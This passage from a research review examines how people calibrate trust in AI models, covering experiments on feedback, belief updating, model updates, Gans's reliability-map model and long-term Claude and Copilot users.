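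The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the 99% level, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392. They are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's predictions rather than people's actual choices. The score at that level depends almost entirely on how much people trusted wrong answers, and they gave wrong answers from both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right. Dividing by each model's highest possible total also removes any credit for making fewer mistakes, so a user might trust GPT-4's errors slightly more than Alpaca's and still receive far fewer of them. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4's errors were no easier to foresee than those of much weaker models.

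*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which workers who know an AI model's size overestimate how much that size improves its work on their task. It also covers workers who underestimate the improvement, and argues that people can't fully eliminate either mistake because a model's true capability is hard to learn.

### Expectations that outlast the evidence

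Seeing more than one answer might correct these beliefs. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, gave 203 online workers 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then learned both true scores. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic, so any difference between the estimates for AI and human partners came from what people believed about AI.

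Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who received feedback adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues analysed participants' guesses of their partner's scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by the test-taker's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. This let them infer the abilities people thought their partner had. Participants noticed that an AI was better at some topics than others, but they expected its abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's, even though the true correlations were similar for both. After the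 first round with a weak AI, for instance, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, although they had been underestimating it on mathematics and video games.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect on decisions. They sorted their mathematics problems into blue and green ones. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned each of 60 problems to a person or to the AI, and saw after each one whether their choice succeeded. They then chose who should do ten more problems of each colour. The best plan was to use people for blue and the AI for green, but someone who sees the AI do much better than people on green may infer that it is more able and must do better on blue too.

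When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it every problem, and 55% chose the best plan. When the researchers presented it as a "black box" with no human features, the figures were 15% and 73%. The mistake was fairly small, since using the AI for every problem would get about 13.2 of the 20 right, compared with 14.4 for the best plan. The experiment had only 117 participants, but the result suggests that a chatbot's human manner encourages people to judge it as they would judge a person.

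The AI systems in these studies are now outdated. Claude Fable 5.2 would easily solve the school mathematics problems, and readers can't judge its reliability from Llama-2's errors. The participants' habits may have outlasted the models, so newer experiments matter a good deal here.

### Errors on easy diagrams

The most direct recent test, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), suggests otherwise. In this preregistered study of 577 American adults, the researchers expected errors on easy tasks to put people off an AI tool more than errors on hard ones.

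Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. For each they saw a sketch of the intended diagram, a written prompt and the tool's result. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then looked at new sketches and bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price for each attempt, and anyone who had bid at least as much paid that price and wrote a prompt. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the attempt is worth to them, so bids measure how much they would rely on the tool.

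More errors led to lower bids, with an average of $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected an effect of five cents, but it might have missed one of a cent or two.

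The bids also suggest that participants were cautious. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and cared only about the average payout, would bid $0.45 after seeing one error in ten answers and $0.25 after seeing five. Actual bids started much lower and fell by only six cents. Participants may have doubted the prompts they had to write as well as the tool, since they did not see the results until the end.

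### What may explain the difference

Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether a tool's errors fit what people expect and how clearly people can see the pattern. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it because they know exactly what it can do. In the diagram experiment, participants saw ten results in order of difficulty, with all the errors at one end, and then a summary. In the mathematics experiment, participants saw only one result before they revised their estimate. With so little evidence, they had to assume something about how the AI's abilities go together, and the easiest assumption was that they go together as a person's do.

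The choice of measure may also matter. Before and after the diagram task, participants answered questions such as whether AI makes them more productive. Errors on easy diagrams lowered these general expectations more than errors on hard ones, which agrees with Dreyfuss and Raux. People may think less of a tool that makes silly mistakes and still pay almost as much to use it. Averaging the bids could also hide an effect, because a participant who had learned that the tool fails at simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged.

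Familiarity with AI is a third possibility. Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while the others did not. Perhaps people who follow AI have heard that it makes strange mistakes. But the researchers did not predict this result, and it comes from one of many subgroup comparisons.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make choices about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected the AI to share their own tastes. People with more experience of generative AI did not predict its choices more accurately, which gives some reason to doubt that familiarity is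 enough.

Most of these problems have no correct answer, so the experiment does not replicate the earlier work on mathematics and trivia, but it does show that people still use human behaviour as a guide to a later model. Together, the studies suggest that people start by assuming an AI resembles a person and can drop that assumption when its errors form an obvious pattern. Such a pattern may be harder to see in ordinary work, which rarely presents ten tasks in order of difficulty with a summary at the end.

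### Gans's bridge

These experiments show what people infer from an AI's answers. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, considers what a careful user could gain by knowing where the AI is reliable and how long it would take to find out.

Gans imagines all tasks laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. At scattered places on the line, called knowledge points, the AI knows the correct answer. Between them it has to estimate from the nearest points on either side. Its expected squared error, σ², is zero at a knowledge point and largest in the middle of a gap. At a distance s from one end of a gap of length X,

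σ² = s(X − s)/X.

This averages X/6 over the whole gap, so longer gaps have larger errors. A user who relies on the AI for a task gets a payoff of 1 − σ²/q, and one who does the task without it gets 0. Higher stakes mean a lower q, so q is high when errors do little harm or are easy to check. The AI is worth using wherever σ² is smaller than q.

To show why averages mislead, Gans compares the AI to a bridge whose pylons are the knowledge points. Spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, and the long ones sag. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

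0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

A walker who will only accept an average span of up to 6 metres should refuse to cross, although the engineer's figure looks safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A benchmark that tests every span the same number of times makes an AI look more reliable than its users will find it, because they spend more of their time in the longer spans. This assumes that a user's tasks are spread evenly along the line. Someone whose whole job falls on a short span will have a much better experience.

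The 6-metre limit corresponds to q = 1. A user who relies on this AI for everything gets an average payoff of 1 − 6.8/6, or about −0.13, and would do better without it. A user of the same AI with a perfect reliability map would use it on the short spans and within about 1.2 metres of the pylons on the long ones, and do everything else by hand. This user gives the AI 43% of the tasks and gains an average of 0.24 across all tasks.

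If errors do half as much harm, q rises to 2. Even the middle of the longest span then breaks even, so the map is no longer useful. Better AI can also make the map unnecessary. Twice as many pylons would cut the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which is safe enough at q = 1. But the walker would still cover 80% of the distance on the longer spans, and a user with higher stakes would still need the map.

### How fast a user can learn the map

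Users don't start out knowing which tasks an AI handles reliably, so they have to learn by checking its work. In Gans's account, each check against ground truth gives a slightly noisy measurement of the AI's error on one task. The user assumes that the AI is similarly reliable on similar tasks, so each check also gives some information about those. Gans supposes that the user always tests the task they are least certain about.

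Gans calls his result a speed limit on mastery. Let m be the user's uncertainty about the least understood task after t checks. Once m has fallen below the noise in a single check, which takes t₀ checks, it satisfies

m ≤ 4 × noise × γ / (t − t₀),

where γ is the most information that t checks could provide about the whole map. If the map is simple, γ soon almost stops growing and m falls quickly. If the map is complicated, γ keeps growing and m falls slowly.

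The more ways tasks differ, the more checks it takes to reduce uncertainty. For one of the rougher kinds of map that the result covers, halving the bound on uncertainty takes about four times as many checks if tasks differ in a single respect, such as length, and about 64 times as many if they differ in five. This fits the common experience that a team can quickly learn whether an AI fills in one standard form correctly, while people who use it for everything are still surprised after months.

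The formula guarantees that this way of testing brings uncertainty below a certain level, though a faster way may exist. In other respects it is optimistic, because it assumes that the user is willing to try the AI where it may fail badly and that similar-looking tasks have similar reliability. Llama-2's two football puzzles looked almost the same, but a user who had checked only the first would have been wrong about the second.

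### The abstention trap

In practice, cautious users avoid the tasks on which they don't trust the AI, so they get no new evidence about those tasks. Gans calls this the abstention trap. In his model, a cautious user gives the AI a task only if a pessimistic estimate of its error is below a threshold q. The user learns only from those tasks, and each result is informative only about tasks within a certain distance.

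Suppose the developer releases a better version. If the improvement lies beyond that distance, the user behaves as before, because the results they see haven't changed. The user gains nothing until they try something new, which they may never do. For example, a lawyer who found in 2024 that an AI couldn't summarise long contracts, and has used it only for emails since, won't find out from those emails whether a newer version can.

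Users more easily discover improvements in tasks close to the ones they already give the AI. If the AI becomes much better at long emails, a lawyer who uses it for them may try a short contract, and then a longer one. Unexpectedly good results on familiar tasks can lead users to try new ones without deliberately experimenting.

Gans's proof assumes that a new version is never worse than the old one at any task, in order to show that people can miss improvements even when trying the new version carries no extra risk. Real updates may make the AI worse at some tasks, in which case people who rely on their experience with the old version can also trust the AI where they no longer should. Repeating tests on old work after each release helps with both problems, provided that the tests include tasks the user has been avoiding. Nobody has to rely on the output of these tests, so even a bad failure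 does very little harm.

### Could developers publish the map?

Morris and colleagues propose that developers do part of this work for everyone by testing each new model on a range of tasks and publishing a jaggedness profile. This is a chart with one bar per task showing how far the model scores above or below the human average. It could appear in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users. The researchers also suggest tutorials that demonstrate a model's weak points, and models that warn users or recommend a different model when a request involves a weak point.

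Profiles would help most with the abstention trap. Someone who had given up on Gemini for visual puzzles could have seen from a chart that Gemini 3 Pro was much better at them. A good profile would also correct the belief that an AI's abilities rise and fall together, because the chart would show uneven bars.

But each bar would have to cover a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues consider using the ten to twenty mental abilities that psychologists distinguish, such as memory and reasoning. These would fit on one chart, but an accountant couldn't tell from a high reasoning score whether the model can reconcile two ledgers. Lists of practical skills are closer to the work people do, but one European list has about 14,000 entries. Any shorter selection averages over many different tasks, so in Gans's terms it gives the average span but not the locations of the pylons.

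A bar above the human average could also easily hide the model's error rate, which users need when deciding whether to check an answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored above that average on the visual puzzles but still got a quarter of them wrong. Developers could simply print the success rate beside each bar.

Users may also get results that differ from the developer's, because they write different prompts, use other software or bring tasks that no benchmark covers. Morris and colleagues call the pattern that users see "perceived jaggedness" and want developers to compare it with the benchmark results. They admit that profiles may confuse people. A very tall bar for mathematics might encourage people to rely too much on the AI for other tasks.

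Morris and colleagues did not test whether profiles help. Anthis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could test this, by giving some participants explicit information about a tool's errors before they decide whether to use it. Even if profiles do help, they could replace only the first part of personal trial and error. An accountant can learn from a profile that a model is weak at reading scanned tables, instead of spending a month finding out. She would still have to try the model on her own clients' ledgers and check the totals against ones she knows to be right.

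## Experiments on learning with and without feedback

Someone who uses an AI model every day may see thousands of its answers in a year, but how much they learn about its reliability depends largely on whether they find out which answers were wrong. In recent experiments, people who learned the truth after every answer adjusted their trust within 50 attempts, and sometimes within four. People who got no feedback kept trusting an assistant that had been wrong every time.

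Frequent use by itself seems to make little difference to how often people over-rely or under-rely on AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compares participants by how often they already used AI. On a question-answering task, the rate of over-reliance was between 27% and 30% in every group, and the rate of under-reliance was between 41% and 45%. But these people had chosen how much to use AI, and frequent users may differ from others in other ways, so experiments that control the feedback are a better test.

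### Fifty guesses about an AI's confidence

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to interpret an AI's stated confidence when it is misleading. The 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw the AI's answer to which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence, from 0% to 100%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately saw whether their judgement was correct, earning one cent each time it was. They did this 50 times, which took most of them about nine minutes.

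The dots themselves gave no help, because there were equal numbers of each colour. The AI was right half the time, so participants could beat a coin toss only by working out how its confidence related to its accuracy. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of AI:

| AI's stated confidence | Best rule for the participant | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
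|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Trust it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| **Overconfident** | Trust it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| **Underconfident** | Trust it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| **Reversed** | Trust it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants did as well with an overconfident AI as with a standard one. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten. The reversed AI, which was usually right when it reported low confidence, was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants still correctly judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers, compared with fewer than 15% of participants in each of the other groups.

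### One step of learning

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a rule from research on how animals and people learn from rewards. After each answer, the participant compares what they expected with what happened and adjusts their trust in proportion to the surprise:

new b = b + α × (g − v).

Here b is the participant's baseline trust in the AI, and v is their estimate of the chance that it was right. The outcome g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the learning rate α sets how much a surprising outcome changes b. The weight they give to the AI's stated confidence, w, also changes this way, but it changes more when that confidence is far from 50%.

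The participant combines the two numbers as log-odds to get v. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The participant's log-odds equal b plus w times the AI's stated log-odds.

A participant with the overconfident AI might start near the group's average, with b at 0.62 and w at 0.55. The AI reports 60% confidence, which is 0.41 in log-odds. The participant's log-odds that the AI is right are then 0.62 + 0.55 × 0.41, or about 0.84, which is a 70% chance. The AI is wrong, so the surprise is 0 − 0.70 = −0.70. The estimated learning rate for baseline trust after a wrong answer was 0.46 in this group, so b falls to 0.62 − 0.46 × 0.70 = 0.30, while w barely changes. The next time the AI reports 60%, the participant gives it a 63% chance of being right. If the AI had been right the first time, that estimate would have risen only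 to 72%, partly because a correct answer would have been less of a surprise.

By the fiftieth trial, the group's average values for b and w put the chance at about 32%. That is low enough for participants to reject most such answers but still too high, because this AI was almost always wrong when it reported 60%.

With the reversed AI, participants had to push w below zero. Among those who failed, the average w ended at about zero, so they had largely stopped treating high confidence as a sign of a right answer, but had not worked out that they could treat it as a sign of a wrong one. After a wrong answer, successful learners changed w about 30 times as fast as those who failed. This figure measures the difference between the two groups but doesn't explain why some people learned so much faster.

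The experiment also gave participants an unusually informative signal. Someone who knew the best rule could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Real agents' confidence ratings are much worse at separating successes from failures, as Rabanser and colleagues found. Even with feedback, users can't learn to spot errors from a score that has little to do with whether the agent succeeded.

### An assistant that is always wrong

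Most people encounter AI errors in conversation, where the model can generate arguments for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on such conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be if it were shrunk to the same size. The questions were hard, and participants got about half right. They then discussed five questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

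The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, a helpful assistant always argued for the correct answer, a mixed one did so twice, and an unhelpful one never did. On the fifth, the assistant always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its side:

| | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
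| **Experiment 1:** feedback, participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **Experiment 2:** no feedback, participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **Experiment 3:** feedback, participant confident and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| **Experiment 3:** no feedback, participant confident and right | 38% | – | 48% |

The third experiment is the strictest test because the researchers randomly decided who got feedback. On the fifth question, participants were on average 95% confident in their initial answer, which was correct, so everyone who switched made a mistake. With feedback, people followed the helpful assistant far more often than the unhelpful one. Without it, they followed the consistently wrong assistant more often than the helpful one (48% against 38%), but that gap could easily be due to chance, so the assistant's record made no detectable difference.

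Feedback also made people easier to mislead when the assistant had a good record. Of those who knew that it had been right four times, 67% then accepted its wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who had talked to an equally helpful assistant without learning that it was right. A user who has correctly learned that a model is good at one kind of task runs the same risk when using it for a task it can't do.

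Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and then lose it rather than gain more. Their first two experiments fit this conclusion well, but the 67% suggests that favorable information can also build trust. So does an exploratory comparison in the fourth experiment, where agreement with the AI was 74% in first conversations and 90% when the AI had a record of being helpful.

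On the first four questions of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with participants who got no feedback, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet by the fifth question, people who had talked to the unhelpful assistant trusted it no less. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

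Some participants in that experiment saw only a claim about which answer was correct. The claim alone persuaded 17% of people on the fifth question, while a conversation persuaded 42%. The assistant's arguments therefore made its wrong answers much more convincing, as GPT-4's fluent notes did for the BCG consultants.

### Prior confidence and human advisers

People who were unsure of their own answer could not tell good advice from bad. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when someone was 50% confident, the AI was about as persuasive when it argued for a false answer as for a true one. At 90% confidence, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for a true answer.

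Confidence protected people mainly when they were right, but 45% of the answers they gave to these questions with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who said they knew more about a subject answered more of its questions correctly at the start, but the AI persuaded them just as often. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that domain experts will catch a model's errors, although it is weak evidence about experts because only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced".

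The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants got feedback. Across conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. A helpful record made the AI more persuasive on the last question, where people agreed with it 90% of the time, compared with 55% when its record was mixed. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

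This does not show that people would trust an AI over a knowledgeable colleague. The human advisers were other participants, told to argue for a randomly chosen answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and even when defending the correct answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. Participants didn't know in advance whether their adviser was a human or an AI, and those with a human could not tell. A senior colleague who knew the subject might well have done better.

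### Beliefs that do not move

Feedback helps only if people revise their beliefs when they get it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked people's beliefs after each answer. Its 240 participants did ten grammar tasks, ten travel-planning tasks and ten questions about images, with a simulated AI whose accuracy varied by type of task. Each time, they chose whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

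The researchers compared the ratings with those of an ideal learner, who treats a starting belief as if it came from a certain number of earlier answers. If that number is ten, expecting the AI to be right 70% of the time is like having seen seven correct answers and three wrong ones. One more wrong answer lowers the expectation to seven out of eleven, or 64%. On average, participants changed their ratings about half as much as the ideal learner. Someone who ended a task 10 points more trusting also began the next one 3 to 4 points more trusting, even though it was a different kind of work.

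*The Belief Update Gate* (August 2026), by the same researchers, reanalysed the data and found that participants did not change their rating at all after 67% of the answers. When they did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as the ideal learner. The average had hidden this pattern. If one person stays at 70% and another drops to 64%, for example, the average is 67%, and it looks as though both have made half the correction. The "gate" is the step that determines whether a rating changes at all, before the size of the change is determined.

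The 95% figure covers only the occasions on which participants changed a rating. An unchanged rating may also hide a small change of mind, since someone who now thinks 68% may not bother to move the slider from 70. But being right from the start doesn't fully explain the unchanged ratings, because participants who never changed a rating in 30 trials ended about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy on average, compared with 21 points for the rest. Many participants kept the same rating throughout one task but not another, so they didn't divide neatly into learners and non-learners. They were more likely to change a rating after a surprising result. Knowledge of AI, trust in automation and enjoyment of hard thinking did not predict whose ratings would stay the same.

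People may also revise a belief and then fail to act on it. The reanalysis identifies this as a separate problem but doesn't measure how common it is. It may have happened in Jones and colleagues' first experiment. Participants with feedback rated the unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 when asked whether they would follow its advice in real life, yet 61% of them had just followed it. However, they gave the rating after the last question, so some may have changed their minds too late to act on it.

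The two problems probably need different remedies. As Biswas and colleagues suggest, a running total of the AI's errors may lower someone's trust when single errors don't. Someone who already distrusts the AI but accepts its answers anyway would probably benefit more from a rule that requires checking them.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of people who use AI models, 49% said that encountering invented answers had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss. Unchanged trust can be reasonable, because a user who already expected some errors has little reason to revise their trust when one appears.

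### When the developer replaces the model

What users learn about one version of a model may be wrong for the next. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make worse decisions even though the new version is more accurate.

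In a game designed to test the idea, online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so players couldn't get better at the task itself and could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its advice would break even. Players could also have the computer work out the answer, in which case they neither earned nor lost money.

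Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Scores improved for players whose new version made no new errors, for instance because it now failed only on small blue squares. Other players got a version that failed on objects Marvin had previously judged correctly. They had to learn its weak points again, and their scores fell below those of players whose AI had not changed.

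The payoffs show how this can happen. If blue squares are 20% of the objects, a player who accepts Marvin's advice on everything else earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the new version is always right about blue squares but wrong about 15% of all objects, all of them objects on which the player trusts it. The player still refuses its advice on blue squares, so average earnings fall to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents even though Marvin has become more accurate.

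Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example it is 65/80, or 81%. They then trained models on real data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. The new models were better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. A 25-fold increase in data is a large update, and a smaller one might preserve more of the old version's correct answers. The researchers also found that training a new model to avoid errors the old one didn't make could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy.

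More recent evidence suggests that people tend to assume that an update has helped. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each round of corrections, they were offered a new version that they knew might be worse. They were best at judging whether it was worse when they watched both versions side by side in a situation where the versions' scores differed most. A demonstration in a randomly chosen situation helped less. Participants may have been more hopeful about updates than ordinary chatbot users because they had supplied the corrections themselves.

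A firm that repeats its tests after each release can compare versions in the same way. Individual users typically have no record of what an update changed, as *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) notes in its discussion of chatbots and mental health. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) repeated mid-2024 experiments in January 2026 and found that newer models from the same families behaved noticeably differently. For example, they were better at using two forecasters' past results to bet on the stronger one.

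### How far these experiments resemble work

The dot task and Bansal and colleagues' game always gave people the correct answer or a payoff immediately. In the dot task, even participants who rejected the AI's answer found out whether it had been right. A programmer who runs a good set of tests on every piece of AI-written code gets close to this kind of feedback, but most other workers do not.

Jones and colleagues list reasons why people may struggle to learn when an AI is reliable. Feedback on financial or career advice may arrive months later. It may also be hard to interpret. For example, a product launch can fail for many reasons besides the AI's market analysis. On some questions, such as how to handle a quarrel with a colleague, nobody ever learns the right answer. People also tend to ask an AI about things they don't know, where its errors are hardest for them to notice.

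Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in much everyday work. The AI in the dot task was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. If a model errs in 5% of its outputs, a user who checks 20 of them has a 36% chance of seeing no errors. If this user began by expecting the AI to be right 90% of the time, and gave that belief the same weight as ten observed answers, 20 correct outputs would raise the ideal learner's estimate to 97%. The true figure is 95%, so a user can learn correctly from what they see and still become too trusting.

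Someone who trusts an AI more will probably check it less. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, builds this into a theory of how people learn to judge claims with AI help. It holds that people learn mainly from their own checks, so they may learn less with an assistant that seems perfectly reliable than with one they know to be fallible. Trattner has so far tested the theory only in simulations, and assumes that people always receive a correct explanation afterwards. At work, checking is often the only way to find out whether the AI was right, so a user who stops checking loses the feedback as well as the practice. If an update then makes the model worse, the user has no sign that they should start checking again.

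The low stakes could have affected the results in either direction. A wrong judgement in the dot task cost participants a one-cent bonus, and participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had no money at stake. People might check more carefully if a mistake could lose them a client, but they might also defer to a confident-sounding AI when short of time. No colleague reviewed the participants' answers. The assistant in Jones and colleagues' experiments was also instructed to argue for false answers, so its errors may have been harder to resist than the accidental errors of an ordinary model, which may retract them when challenged.

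Users can get some of the missing feedback by checking a random sample of outputs, including those that look right. If one output in 20 contains an error, a user needs to check 59 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Ten colleagues who use the same model for the same kind of task could do this with six checks each if they share what they find.

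## Long-term and expert users of Claude

AI companies' records cover people using a model for their own work over months or years, unlike the short experiments on trust and feedback. Anthropic has used such records to study who gets the best results from Claude. People who signed up long ago do better than newcomers, and people who know the subject of the task do better than those who don't. It is much harder to tell whether the long-term users learned anything from using Claude.

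### A gap of three to five points

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), published in March, examined a million conversations from one week in February. Some came from the chat service Claude.ai and others from the interface that developers use to build Claude into their own products. The researchers compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

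Long-term users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users' did, but long-term users may have brought Claude easier tasks. For example, say Claude succeeds at 80% of coding tasks and 60% of legal questions for both groups. If coding makes up 70% of long-term users' conversations and 45% of newer users', and legal questions make up the rest, the groups will succeed 74% and 69% of the time. This produces a 5-point gap even though neither group is better at using Claude.

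The researchers therefore compared the two groups within narrow task categories, such as financial analysis of particular companies. This comparison would eliminate the gap in the invented example. It reduced the gap in the real data from five points to about three, so the mix of tasks seems to explain around two points of the difference.

They then added controls for the Claude model, the kind of use and the user's country. The gap rose slightly, to about 4 points, so long-term users did not do better only because they picked a stronger model, used Claude more for work or lived in different places. On balance, these differences had made the gap look slightly smaller. Controlling for the model may remove a real benefit of experience, because users can learn to choose the right model for a task.

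None of these controls measures the user's personal characteristics. Two people who ask for the same kind of financial analysis may differ in training, patience and experience with other chatbots. Tasks in the same category can also differ in difficulty. The schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rises by almost a year for each year since sign-up, so long-term users may be bringing harder versions of the same tasks. If so, 4 points would understate their advantage.

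Anthropic's summary gives a larger figure, a 10% higher success rate. This is presumably a relative difference, since 5 points is 10% of 50%. But newer users probably succeed more than half the time. In a January report, Anthropic estimated that success on Claude.ai falls to 50% only for tasks that would take a person about 19 hours, and requests such as haikus and sports scores take much less time. If newer users succeed 65% of the time, 5 points is an improvement of just under 8%, and the 3-point gap within tasks is an improvement of less than 5%. The summary also says that task selection does not explain the 10%, although task selection does explain about two-fifths of the gap.

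Long-term users also revised Claude's output over several rounds more often, and they were 8.7 percentage points less likely just to hand over an instruction, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. A year earlier, Anthropic had suggested that experienced users might delegate more. Long-term users may revise more because they have learned not to trust a first draft, and each round gives them another chance to notice a mistake. The difference may equally reflect the kind of work they do, since the tasks with the most long-standing users included revising manuscripts and raising money for start-ups, while newcomers were more likely to want ideas for party food.

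### Practice, early adopters and people who left

Anthropic says the results are consistent with learning by doing, but acknowledges two other explanations. Early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

The early-adopter explanation is worth taking seriously. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) describes early adopters as highly technical, and it treats time since sign-up as a proxy for enthusiasm when it examines users' hopes for their careers. That choice is sensible, but it makes time since sign-up hard to interpret as a measure of practice.

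Dissatisfied users leaving could produce the whole gap. If 1,000 people sign up, and half of them succeed 80% of the time and half 60%, the average is 70%. If all the more successful users stay for the next six months but 57% of the others give up, the average among those who remain is 74%, although nobody has improved. Controlling for the task doesn't remove this effect if the people who left were worse at the same tasks.

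A single week of data can't settle the matter, because

time since sign-up = date of conversation − date of sign-up.

When every conversation takes place in the same week, everyone with a year's experience also joined a year ago, so the researchers can't separate the effect of practice from differences between early and late joiners. Following the same people over several months can separate them, but Claude also changes during that time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 three months before the February sample and Opus 4.6 during it, so a user's results may have improved that winter because of a better model rather than better habits.

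Randomly deciding when people get access would solve most of these problems. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) describes a six-month experiment that would be a suitable starting point. Half of its 7,137 workers received an AI tool inside their email, document and meeting software. The experiment measured changes in how people worked, not how well they judged the AI, but researchers could extend it by giving the other half access at the end and asking both groups to do the same tasks, with known answers, on the same version of the model. The groups would differ in how much practice they had but not, on average, in enthusiasm. The comparison would have to include workers who received the tool and then ignored it, or the problem of people dropping out would return.

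### Copilot users over six months

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) provides the best independent evidence. It followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The study excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so most of the users were probably new. It compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter.

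Heavy users did much better than light ones. People active on at least 26 days completed summarising tasks 19 percentage points more often than people active on ten days or fewer, and research tasks 7.5 points more often. But the two groups already differed in their first conversations. Individuals' completion rates rose by only 0 to 2% over time, and the differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Copilot's users as a group improved over the six months, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from those who joined earlier. Hicke and Tomlinson cite Anthropic's study as an example of differences between cohorts, which can occur without any individual changing.

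The measure of success is weak. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each task was complete, and two people who labelled a sample agreed with each other only 62% of the time. The model often marked a conversation incomplete because the user had no definite task and had typed only "Hi". Heavy users may therefore score well partly because they ask for something specific. Still, such errors would affect both comparisons, so they don't easily explain why one difference is so much larger than the other.

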